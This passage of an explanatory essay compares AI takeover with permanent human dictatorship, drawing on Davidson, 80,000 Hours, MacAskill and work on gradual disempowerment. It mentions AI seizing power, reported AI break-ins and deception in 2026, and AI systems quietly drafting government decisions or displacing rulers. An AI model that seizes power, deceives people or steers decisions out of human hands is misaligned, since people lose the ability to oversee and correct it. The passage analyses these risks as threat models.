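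He replies that whether an AI seizes power depends more on whether it accepts human control than on how good its other goals are, so an AI could take over and still care about human welfare. He also concedes that developers increasingly train AI on automated tasks that reward success, which may make future systems less kind than those he knew in January 2025. The break-ins and deception that developers reported in 2026 add to the doubt that training rewards only good behavior.

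Several commenters disagreed on LessWrong, where Davidson's essay, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, also appeared. One argued that AI is much more likely than people are to cause human extinction, because hardly any competent person wants that, while many goals an AI might acquire by accident would lead to it. The commenter also thought that even terrible human rule leaves a chance of something better later. Another replied that Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't. A third preferred extinction to rule by someone willing to impose severe suffering.

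People under an ordinary dictatorship have a strong hope of eventually escaping a bad ruler, but permanent rule would remove that hope. Davidson's point about ruthless people applies best to someone who takes over the world in a coup. The leaders of an established state that pulls ahead in AI may have reached office in more ordinary ways, although rising through the Chinese Communist Party also takes some ruthlessness.

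### Would a secure regime relax?

Some people expect a regime that could never fall to treat its people better. Autocrats censor newspapers and torture dissidents partly because they fear losing power. Davidson and 80,000 Hours both note that a ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to do either. AI could also make everyone rich, so a ruler could be generous at little cost to himself.

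But 80,000 Hours doesn't find this especially convincing, since spite and fanaticism would remain, and a secure ruler would face no penalty for breaking his promises. The best-known relaxations, in the Soviet Union and China, also seem to have happened because Stalin and Mao died and people with other ideas replaced them, which permanent rule would prevent. Under Xi, China has become richer and better armed than ever while tightening censorship. Its leaders may still feel insecure, however, so this is only modest evidence about how a regime that could not fall would behave.

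A ruler might also stop repressing people because he had changed their preferences. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone chooses, and thinks parents or governments may eventually be able to choose human children's preferences too. A dictator whose citizens were designed to approve of him would not need secret police. Life under his rule might be pleasant, but nobody would argue with him, so he might never discover his moral mistakes. MacAskill thinks moral progress often depends on such arguments.

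### Would democracies stay democratic?

The case for a democratic leader assumes that the country will remain democratic, which AI could make less likely. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a sudden takeover, as AI replaces human labor and thinking and so weakens controls such as voting and consumer choice. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and educated, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most tax revenue, that reason would disappear.

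80,000 Hours describes an imaginary American version. Fearing that China will overtake it, the United States puts all its AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. When the president tries to block a merger between two AI companies, the council's economic models predict collapse, and the attempt fails. Elections continue, but AI systems that favor one company now draft most of the decisions. In this scenario, fear of a Chinese lead helps cause the permanent rule that a democratic lead was supposed to prevent, without anyone staging a coup.

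*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly treats authoritarianism as a set of practices that can occur under any type of government. But democracies start with courts, rival parties and a free press, which give people a chance to notice and resist such changes. In the example above, B remains the better leader unless its chance of becoming like A is above 60%. Someone who believes AI will end democracy everywhere should put that chance close to 100% and prefer whichever state is less likely to lose control.

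Dictators could lose their power gradually too. David Duvenaud, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked in an interview with Robert Wiblin how kings who once owned everything ended up as figureheads. A ruler who let AI write his laws, command his army and choose what he read might keep his title while the AI made the decisions.
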